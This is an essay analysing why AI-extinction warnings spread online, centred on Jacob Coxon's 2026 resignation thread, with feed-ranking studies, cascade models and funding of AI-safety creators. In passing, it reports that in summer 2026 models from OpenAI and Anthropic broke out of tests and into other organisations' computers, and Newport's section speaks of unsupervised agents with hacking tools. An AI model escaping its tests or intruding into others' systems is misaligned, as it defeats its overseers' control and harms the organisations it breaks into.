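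Total views = V / (1 − R)

Suppose one viewer in 1,000 reposts a warning and each repost brings 900 new views. Each view then leads to an average of 0.9 new views, so R is 0.9 and the total is 10 times the initial views. If each repost brings 990 new views, R is 0.99 and the total is 100 times the initial views. A 10% increase in views per repost therefore increases the total tenfold. A post that starts with 20,000 views would end with 200,000 in the first case and 2 million in the second.

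Ranking affects R mostly by changing how many views each repost brings, while wording affects it by changing the chance that a viewer reposts. Moral contagion is the finding that each moral-emotional word goes with about 12% more reposts in total, after all the rounds of reposting. If R is 0.8, a rise of only about 2% in each viewer's chance of reposting would produce that increase. A word could therefore noticeably raise the total even if its effect on each viewer is barely detectable.

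If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies. Each round is larger than the last until something lowers R, which happens fairly soon on any real platform.

The formula gives an average, and luck matters a lot, especially early on. If a post with an R of 0.9 starts with 1,000 views and each viewer has a one in 1,000 chance of reposting it, there is a 37% chance that nobody does and it stops at 1,000 views. Some identical posts would reach many tens of thousands. If one warning spreads and another doesn't, that is therefore weak evidence that the first was better written.

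### Where the model fails

In the model, new views come from reposts, but X's For You feed also shows posts to strangers when nobody they follow has reposted them. Garbage Day's *When The Algorithm Decides World War III Is Starting* mentions an X post mocking a pop song that had nearly 100 million views and close to 10,000 shares, or about one share for every 10,000 views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation post had one repost for every 200 views. If all the mocking post's views had come from shares, each share would have had to bring in about 10,000 views, 50 times as many as each repost of Sharma's post could have. X more likely recommended the mocking post directly to most of the people who saw it.

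Messages also spread when other people reword them. The same newsletter describes how Alex Plitsas, a CNN analyst, posted one Saturday that President Trump was reviewing options for strikes on Yemen. The post got a few hundred shares. Popular accounts then rewrote it to say that the United States was *preparing* a large-scale attack, and one version got thousands of shares. By midnight the newsletter author's feed was full of people who expected nuclear war. Counting reposts of the original would have missed nearly all of this, including the change in meaning. Such changes are a particular danger for warnings about AI, because a rewrite can easily drop the probability from "more than a 10% chance within ten years", just as the popular accounts dropped the uncertainty from Plitsas's post.

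The formula also doesn't account for press coverage. It treats the initial views as fixed, but a television report can send new viewers to a post days later and inform millions more people who never open X. A post with an R of 0.5 might therefore reach more people than one with an R of 0.9 if only the first is covered on television.

Finally, R falls as a post spreads. People who follow one AI researcher often follow several, so later reposts increasingly go to people who have already seen the post, and X's filters remove it from their feeds. If half of a repost's potential audience has already seen the post, an R of 1.2 drops to 0.6 and the spread starts to shrink. People who care about AI also tend to see the post first, and the less interested people who see it later are probably less inclined to repost it.

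The branching model helps explain why results are so uneven, but it is poor at predicting how far a particular warning will spread. R is hard to estimate until a post has spread, and by then it has usually changed.

### What experiments on feeds have found

None of the main studies of engagement ranking measured content about AI risk. Most are about party politics, where hostility between groups is the obvious thing to measure. Their results show what this kind of ranking can do, but applying them to extinction warnings involves some guesswork.

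*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for each of 806 users in February 2023 with a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts the user followed. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

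A later study suggests one reason for the mismatch. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their values and then examined their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that For You was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. People reply to what offends them, and X gives replies a high weight even though they make up less than 7% of interactions, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. An earlier experiment, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let people rank their feeds by values they had chosen, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking.

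Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted this explanation. He said that angry replies had been causing people to see more such posts, and that X had changed the formula in July by giving the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts. The code actually adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. Bier said the change had greatly reduced ragebait, but Engadget's writer hadn't noticed any improvement. If it did work, warnings about AI from strangers now face more competition from friends' posts about other things.

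Experiments that assign feeds at random give better evidence of how feeds affect attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one carried out with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and for ten days it moved them down in some people's feeds and up in others'. Those who saw fewer of these posts ended up about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more ended up about 2 points colder. Two points is about as much as Americans' feelings had shifted in three years. Researchers could use a similar extension to move warnings about AI up and down and then ask people how worried they are, and they wouldn't need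 X's permission.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the whole ranking system instead of one kind of post. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and some of their opinions moved to the right. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change.

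That asymmetry may explain why a large experiment during the 2020 election found no significant effect on polarization. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) took Facebook and Instagram users off the ranked feed for three months, but these users had already had ranked feeds for years. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. Someone who follows an AI safety campaigner because of one viral post might likewise keep getting warnings long after the post has left the feed.

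## The Coxon resignation: why one warning spread and earlier ones did not

Jacob Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. More senior researchers had left both companies with similar warnings and received far less attention.

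### From 8 to 13 September

The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about the resignation at 7:46 PM Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, and Coxon's first post followed at 8:04, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a column that opposes stricter AI regulation. Coxon had evidently briefed the newspaper in advance. The column supposes that the newspaper published a few minutes early by accident.

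Coxon began his seven posts by announcing his resignation and accusing both companies he had worked for, OpenAI and Anthropic, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In the third post, he said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He then said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. In the sixth post, he suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities. He also urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

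Within 15 minutes, three people who work on AI policy had quoted the thread to their followers: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's interview on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day.

At 9:27 PM Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. He said companies carry on regardless because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe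 Benton, a third safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The first post had nearly 76 million views overnight, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, and 86 million by Wednesday morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. That morning Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in support of a bill to ban superintelligence, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois followed 42 minutes later. The thread gave Sanders a new argument for a bill he had announced five days before the resignation.

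Within a day Coxon had appeared on NBC, CNN and Fox News. Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) reports that he qualified his warning in these interviews. He said that current models pose no significant risk and can at worst hack something, but that he was worried about models that might exist in a year, or perhaps two or three. Hubinger posted a similar clarification. Some people who saw the original posts probably missed these clarifications.

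By Thursday the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to get this kind of attention, wished people a happy "Coxon Day", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories. On Sunday he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The heads of OpenAI and xAI soon backed the idea of a slowdown, as did Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind.

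The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's thread and found that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had also objected to a private company launching such a gamble, and Amodei's plan left Anthropic to set its own pace, at least at first. But the plan also called for regulation to bind companies that wouldn't join voluntarily, so it is somewhat closer to Coxon's position than paddo allows.

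### What the counts can show

The first post had about 123 million views after 24 hours and 169 million by the morning of 13 September, so nearly three quarters of those views came on the first day. The table compares it with Hubinger's reply and two earlier resignation posts, one by Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, and one by Mrinank Sharma.

| Post | When counted | Views | Reposts | Views per repost |
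|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | September 2026 | 6.1 million | Not given | – |
| Sharma, February 2026 | After 48 hours | About 1 million | About 5,000 | About 200 |
| Coxon, first post | 13 September 2026 | 169 million | 164,000 | About 1,030 |
| Hubinger's reply | 10 September 2026 | 37.2 million | 8,720 | About 4,300 |

The figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg. According to a note on the article, *Fortune* journalists used generative AI as a research tool and an editor checked the information. paddo rounds the same two figures but also cites Lichtenberg, so this may not be an independent check. The figures for Coxon are much more reliable. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, reproduced the post on 12 September with 167 million views, 162,000 reposts and 783,000 likes, which is consistent with paddo's count of 790,000 likes a day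 later.

Coxon's post therefore got one repost for every 1,030 views, while Sharma's got one for every 200. Coxon's lower rate may reflect a wider audience rather than a post less worth sharing, because the people who see a post first tend to be the most interested in its subject. If Coxon's first million views produced 5,000 reposts, as Sharma's did, and the other 168 million produced 159,000, the overall rate would still be about one repost for every 1,030 views. The two posts may therefore have done equally well among people who already cared about AI.

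The ratio also doesn't measure how many new views each repost brought, which matters just as much in the branching model, or how many views came from X's recommendations and television coverage instead. It doesn't separate supporters from critics either. The investor Bill Ackman quoted the thread and called it worrying, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, but critics quoted it too.

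### How similar the earlier warnings were

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Both men accused a leading company of neglecting safety, but the line Lichtenberg quotes from Leike, about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", could apply to companies outside AI and gives no date by which everyone might be dead.

Sharma's letter differed even more. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he feared a series of interconnected crises, and AI was only one of them. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the letter ran to two pages with footnotes and that Sharma planned to study poetry and become "invisible". His resignation also competed for attention, since at least four prominent people at AI companies quit publicly within about a week.

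Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and announced his departure in January 2025, is a closer match. He called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment, according to Fortune (2025). Coxon also compared the race to a gamble and criticized it, but he added the claim that insiders believe AI could kill everyone by 2030.

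In Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics blogger Noah Smith lists Adler among several predecessors and says he is unsure why Coxon's warning spread so much further. Coxon's wording may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people had been saying for years that AI could kill everyone, often more bluntly.

### Confirmation by colleagues

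paddo's explanation is that the earlier resignations met with silence from colleagues, whereas this time current employees agreed in public. A resignation on its own is one person's claim, and critics can put it down to a grudge. When the company's head of alignment science endorses it and attaches a number, it looks more like a disclosure. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also says that Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

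The timing makes paddo's explanation hard to check. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that replies, including Hubinger's, started arriving within minutes, but Hubinger replied after 83 minutes, at 9:27 PM. If Coxon's post was already spreading widely by then, the reply may have been partly a result of its success. A sharp rise in hourly views after the reply would support paddo's explanation, but the published counts don't begin until the next morning.

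Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views by 10 September, according to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026). Coxon's post passed 150 million views that day. Most views of the post therefore came without a view of the reply, though many people would have read about Hubinger in the news.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies (more than 1,300, according to Nolan) signed the letter about deliberately pacing AI development, but it didn't get a similar reaction either. The signatories included some of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked for policy tools, which made it a much less interesting story than a safety chief who thinks his industry may kill everyone.

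### Planned press coverage

The story appeared in a major newspaper and on X at almost the same time, which must have helped it spread. It reached people who don't use X, and other journalists could treat it as news straight away. ContentGrip calls this a hybrid launch.

Earlier departures also had press coverage. Geoffrey Hinton, who was far more famous than Coxon, explained his exit from Google to the *New York Times* in 2023 and warned of catastrophe. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 with an essay in the same newspaper, though the comparison is loose because her subject was advertising in ChatGPT. Newspaper coverage alone is evidently not enough to make a warning spread as Coxon's did.

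### An audience that was already worried

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that by September 2026 people were more receptive to warnings about AI than they had been to the earlier ones. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People who had ignored AI now had reasons to think it was powerful and sometimes out of control.

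Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Several polling organisations found that American opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. There was no similar backlash to help Hinton's warning spread in 2023.

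Matt Shumer's essay about AI and jobs appeared in the same week as Sharma's letter and had tens of millions of views within two days, which counts against this explanation of Sharma's small audience. Many Americans were evidently ready to read something alarming about AI in February. They may not have been ready for warnings of extinction, which the summer's break-ins made easier to imagine. People angry about their electricity bills have a good reason to dislike an AI company, but that anger gives them little reason to think its products will kill them.

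Public worry about AI probably helped Coxon's warning spread, but it can't explain why Pachocki's warning, made at about the same time, didn't spread as widely. Pachocki, who was far more senior than Coxon, published an essay about the dangers of self-improving AI on 6 September. It drew attention within the industry but doesn't seem to have reached the wider public in the same way.

### Three kinds of cascade

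Commentators also described the episode as a cascade, by which they meant at least three different things.

A preference cascade happens when people voice a view they had kept private because they see others voicing it. According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied the term to the replies from Anthropic's staff. An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how sensitive the process can be. Suppose ten employees privately fear extinction from AI. One will speak up alone, one will speak after one colleague has, one after two have, and so on, up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second employee waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first speaks. Outsiders would probably conclude that the employees in the second case were far less worried, although their opinions are the same.

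This could explain why Anthropic's staff responded so differently in February and September without their beliefs changing much. It also fits Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private. Other insiders did follow, including Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI. Williams put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

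But the fear was never very secret. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and the heads of the main companies had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Employees may have kept to themselves their own estimates of how likely extinction was and by when. A preference cascade among a few dozen employees also wouldn't explain 169 million views by people who had nothing to hide from an employer.

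In an information cascade, people copy earlier opinions even when their own information points the other way. Suppose each person gets a private clue about whether a claim is true, the clue is right two times in three, and people announce their opinions in turn. If the first two say the claim is true, the third should agree even if her own clue suggests it is false, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so the announcements from then on add no information. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The first two are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine, so a crowd that becomes unanimous this way is wrong one time in five, however large it grows.

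This description doesn't fit Hubinger and Marks, who work on the problem and had their own evidence. It better fits a politician or celebrity who joined in on Thursday. So the agreement of three informed colleagues may be stronger evidence than the hundreds of thousands of likes that came later, though colleagues who share an office and assumptions are not independent of each other.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein introduced the third idea, the availability cascade, in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall examples, so each repetition makes the risk seem more plausible, which leads to more repetition. They add that people may repeat a fear, or keep quiet about their doubts, to protect their reputations. For example, they argue that publicity drove alarm well beyond the evidence at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York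 State built beside buried chemical waste.

Software engineer Bryan Cantrill tells a story about this sort of alarm in *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026). As a first-year student, he went into a crowded computer room with some friends and announced, falsely, that a virus was spreading through the machines. People ejected their disks, pulled out cables, screamed and ran, and the pranksters couldn't stop the panic. Seeing others panic presumably made the virus more believable.

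The virus didn't exist, but people could have reacted the same way to a real one. As Lichtenberg points out, an availability cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make his claim more credible than Hinton's, and calling the reaction a cascade doesn't refute his claim.

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the warning reached people who don't follow technology. A friend of Forlini's who covers the arts asked a group chat about "the impending AI apocalypse". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Kuran and Sunstein describe this kind of repetition, but an availability cascade also requires belief to rise, which view counts don't measure.

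### Chance

The best evidence on luck comes from an experiment with pop songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website called Music Lab, where more than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started at zero.

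The eight worlds had different hits, although they should have had similar ones without social influence. Popular songs also became more popular than they did among visitors who saw no counts. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th of the 48 songs among those visitors, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

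Coxon's resignation happened only once, so we can't observe how often his thread would have spread. If September 2026 could be run eight times, the thread might fail in seven of them, and a rerun of January 2025 might make Adler famous. If ten equally good warnings each had an independent one in ten chance of spreading widely, there would be a 39% chance that exactly one did. People would then look for whatever was special about that one, and they would surely find something, since no two resignations are the same.

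The experiment shows that a big gap in popularity can come from a small difference in quality, or from none. But downloading a song is very different from sharing a warning about extinction, and we can't use the experiment to work out how much of the gap between 1 million and 169 million views was luck.

In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered over time. Early support from a few well-connected people could have given Coxon's thread a similar advantage, though it probably couldn't have made a post spread if nobody else found it interesting.

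A single case can't separate most of these explanations, because nearly all of them predict a sudden rise in views and public agreement. Their other predictions differ. If the public mood was decisive, similar warnings in the following months should also do well, whereas most should get little attention if luck was decisive. If people were copying one another, hiding the counts of likes and reposts should reduce sharing, which X could test. For now, the public mood and the colleagues' replies seem the most plausible causes, with luck playing a large but unknown part.

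### Criticisms of the thread

Critics most often complained that Coxon produced no evidence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused him of "vagueposting" without proof of specific negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing non-public about either company. When *Wired* asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet." He also told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

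These answers seem to conflict with the first post, which says that neither company is acting responsibly. They are consistent with it only if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, which seems to be Coxon's view. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was repeating in public what researchers discuss in private, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Public agreement from several insiders is better evidence of what insiders believe than a leaked memo would be. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true than that they hold it. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to say what his colleagues think, but says that nobody in Coxon's camp has explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine would kill every human.

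Forlini also complains that Coxon proposed no legislation. This is a little unfair, since Coxon's sixth post mentions a temporary ban. But the first post had the 169 million views, and many of those viewers probably never reached the sixth.

Critics also attacked Coxon over his short time at Anthropic, but accounts of its length differ. Coxon says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had been there for four months, which would mean he joined around early May 2026. The commentator Jordan Schachtel claims it was less than two months, citing among other things a photograph from a conference on 8 July, according to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026). paddo, citing the *Daily Caller*, says he joined in July, but under a heading that gives his time there as four months. Marcus dismisses some of the claims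 about Coxon's tenure as lies, possibly derived from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

Whether Coxon worked at Anthropic for seven weeks or 17 makes little difference to how much he gave up by resigning, because the company's shares vest after six months and he left before then in either case. He kept his equity in OpenAI. The length of his stay matters more for his authority on Anthropic's culture, since he would have seen less of it in seven weeks than in 17. Hubinger and Marks, who both still worked there, supported what he said about the culture.

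### The charge of coordination

Parker Thayer of Capital Research called the thread the start of a sophisticated, well-funded campaign to win support for regulating AI. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued more narrowly on the *All-In* podcast that an existing network of advocates carried the message to the public. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon believed in AI doom long before he joined OpenAI and chose his timing with the network's support.

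Some of this is well supported. In 2022 Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Good Ventures, a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds work on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker associated with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and over $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. *Follow the Power* also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, and the column doesn't explain how the two organizations are connected. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic.

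When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he replied, "Not at all." That is hard to reconcile with his later statement that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified his posts. He had also given a newspaper the story beforehand.

Lambert's reading seems about right. He guesses that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which would be normal practice for anyone making an announcement, but he thinks nobody involved expected the result. No published document shows a funder directing any of the posts. Funding does little to explain why this warning spread, because the network and its funders were already in place when Sharma resigned in February.

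### Cal Newport's objection

Most critics attacked Coxon, but the computer scientist Cal Newport was more disturbed by the colleagues who agreed with Coxon. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes them as employees of an American company who announced that they were building something like a weapon of mass destruction, said they probably couldn't prevent an accident, and showed no interest in stopping.

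Newport doesn't believe that systems built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks Hubinger was really talking about a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision, like those behind the summer's break-ins. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue.

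Hubinger's clarification contradicts this reading. He called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about a superintelligence that emerges from AI improving itself. Newport's title is also misleading, since a threat expresses an intention and Hubinger was predicting an accident he wants to prevent. The remedy may also cost more than Newport expects. Customers don't need agents with hacking tools, but they pay for agents that can work unsupervised for hours, like the one Shumer left running for four.

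Newport's moral complaint is harder to answer. If Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, it is reasonable to ask why he helps a company build it. The usual answer, which Marks's posts touch on, is that less careful companies would build it anyway. That answer works only if Anthropic makes the outcome safer by taking part. Coxon told NBC he had concluded the opposite, because people who stay inside end up perpetuating the race.

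## Paying creators to carry the message, for and against

No one has shown that people were paid to share Jacob Coxon's thread, but many other messages about AI do reach people because somebody paid. Groups that fear extinction and groups that want lighter regulation both hire creators (people who already have an audience on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram) in much the same way.

A funder gives money to a campaign group. The group, or a marketing agency working for it, approaches a creator and sends a brief with the points to make and sometimes suggested wording. The creator makes the post and should label it as paid. The post often ends with a call to action, such as a link for emailing a legislator, and the group counts how many people use it. Viewers who see the label "ad" know that somebody paid for the post, but not who. Even if the label names the campaign group, they still don't know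 who funds it.

### The AI safety side

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared AI catastrophe spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Paying for popular videos is a newer strategy. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views across its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow got 1.8 million.

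A creator who takes the money may not agree with the message. Green said he wants viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some viewers who trust Green may therefore take the warning more seriously than he does.

ControlAI wants reach partly for its own sake. In reply to a comment about its work, it said it is trying to build common knowledge of the risk, so that people know that other people know about it. That could help start a preference cascade.

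ControlAI also lobbies directly. Its *2025 Impact report* says it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. Its mass audience seems to have contributed little to that. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which won over an estimated five to ten parliamentarians.

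Fellowships support creators for a period instead of paying for a particular video. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley took about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made was about AI's impact on society. Creators could meet that condition with videos about automation that never mentioned extinction. Most of the fellows were new to AI safety, which was part of their appeal. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos mainly about work, has an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. Probably few of her viewers follow AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute runs a similar scheme for individual projects. It had funded 30 about a year after the launch, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

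80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, makes its own videos. Its channel, AI in Context, had its first big success with a video about the *AI 2027* scenario. Chen and Abramovitch put the video's cost at $126,000, including about $75,000 of staff time, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*

The best-known film on the subject is *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI. Its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube when The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote about it. That figure doesn't measure how many people watched the film, and some of the views may have come from ads, since distributors often advertise their trailers.

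### What a dollar buys

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published their estimate in September 2025 to help donors compare AI safety channels. They had a stake in the result because both were involved with Manifund, a funding platform. Chen wrote that videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund and that it might start a fellowship for creators.

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

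Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. Qa is the value of the audience, where a person picked at random from the world scores 1. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the estimator wants viewers to hear.

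As an example, Miles's score is reconstructed here from the published figures and the discussion beneath them. Abramovitch estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching Miles's channel, assuming they watch a third of each video. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. He set Qa at 12. Qf is 1 by definition, and Qm also appears to be 1. The score is therefore 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1, or about 379 per dollar.

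The table shows how the score changes under other assumptions. Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, an audience weight of 4. Miles replied that his channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes and that his videos for another channel, Computerphile, added about 97 million. He also said he had received only about $300,000 in funding.

| Assumptions for Miles | Minutes watched | Cost | Audience weight | Score per dollar |
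|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's figures | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| Same audience weight as Rational Animations | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| No audience weight | 31.6 million | $1 million | 1 | 32 |
| Miles's watch time for his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| All of Miles's corrections | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |

The last row is probably too generous. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include pay Miles had gone without, which is a real cost even if no donor covered it.

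Abramovitch chose the weight of 12 mainly because all of the about 50 people he asked to name AI safety YouTubers mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met most of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday, and he conceded that this biased the sample. The weight makes sense for a donor who wants to recruit researchers, but one who wants to reach voters would have little reason to count each of Miles's viewers as 12 people.

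The dispute with Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, shows the effect of the weights even more clearly. In the comments on the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), Trazzi corrected his watch time to 4.15 million minutes and accepted a cost of $26,000, which makes 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch's combined weight of 0.1 for the clips would lower the score to 16, while Trazzi's own weight of 1.0 would leave it at 160. Abramovitch and Chen had calculated that a Super Bowl advertisement would score about 24 and that good AI safety channels score 150 to 300. The choice of weight therefore determines whether Trazzi's clips were a worse buy than a Super Bowl advertisement or comparable to good AI safety channels.

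Another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes, and Trazzi's clips came first with 217, against 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. This ranking makes sense if the first minute of a warning matters far more than the hundredth. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, disagreed, arguing that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos because they rarely persuade anyone to do anything. Spartz put the usual price of sponsoring a long video at $30,000 to $70,000 per million views. At those rates, ControlAI's two sponsored videos would have cost about $100,000 to $240,000 in total.

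If the aim is to get people to act, it would be better to count actions. Trazzi gives the example of a small channel, Siliconversations, whose video urging viewers to email their representatives produced 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations got many more views but fewer emails. The smaller video was entirely about sending the email. (Neither number shows whether the videos changed anyone's mind, since some of the people who wrote may have been worried already.)

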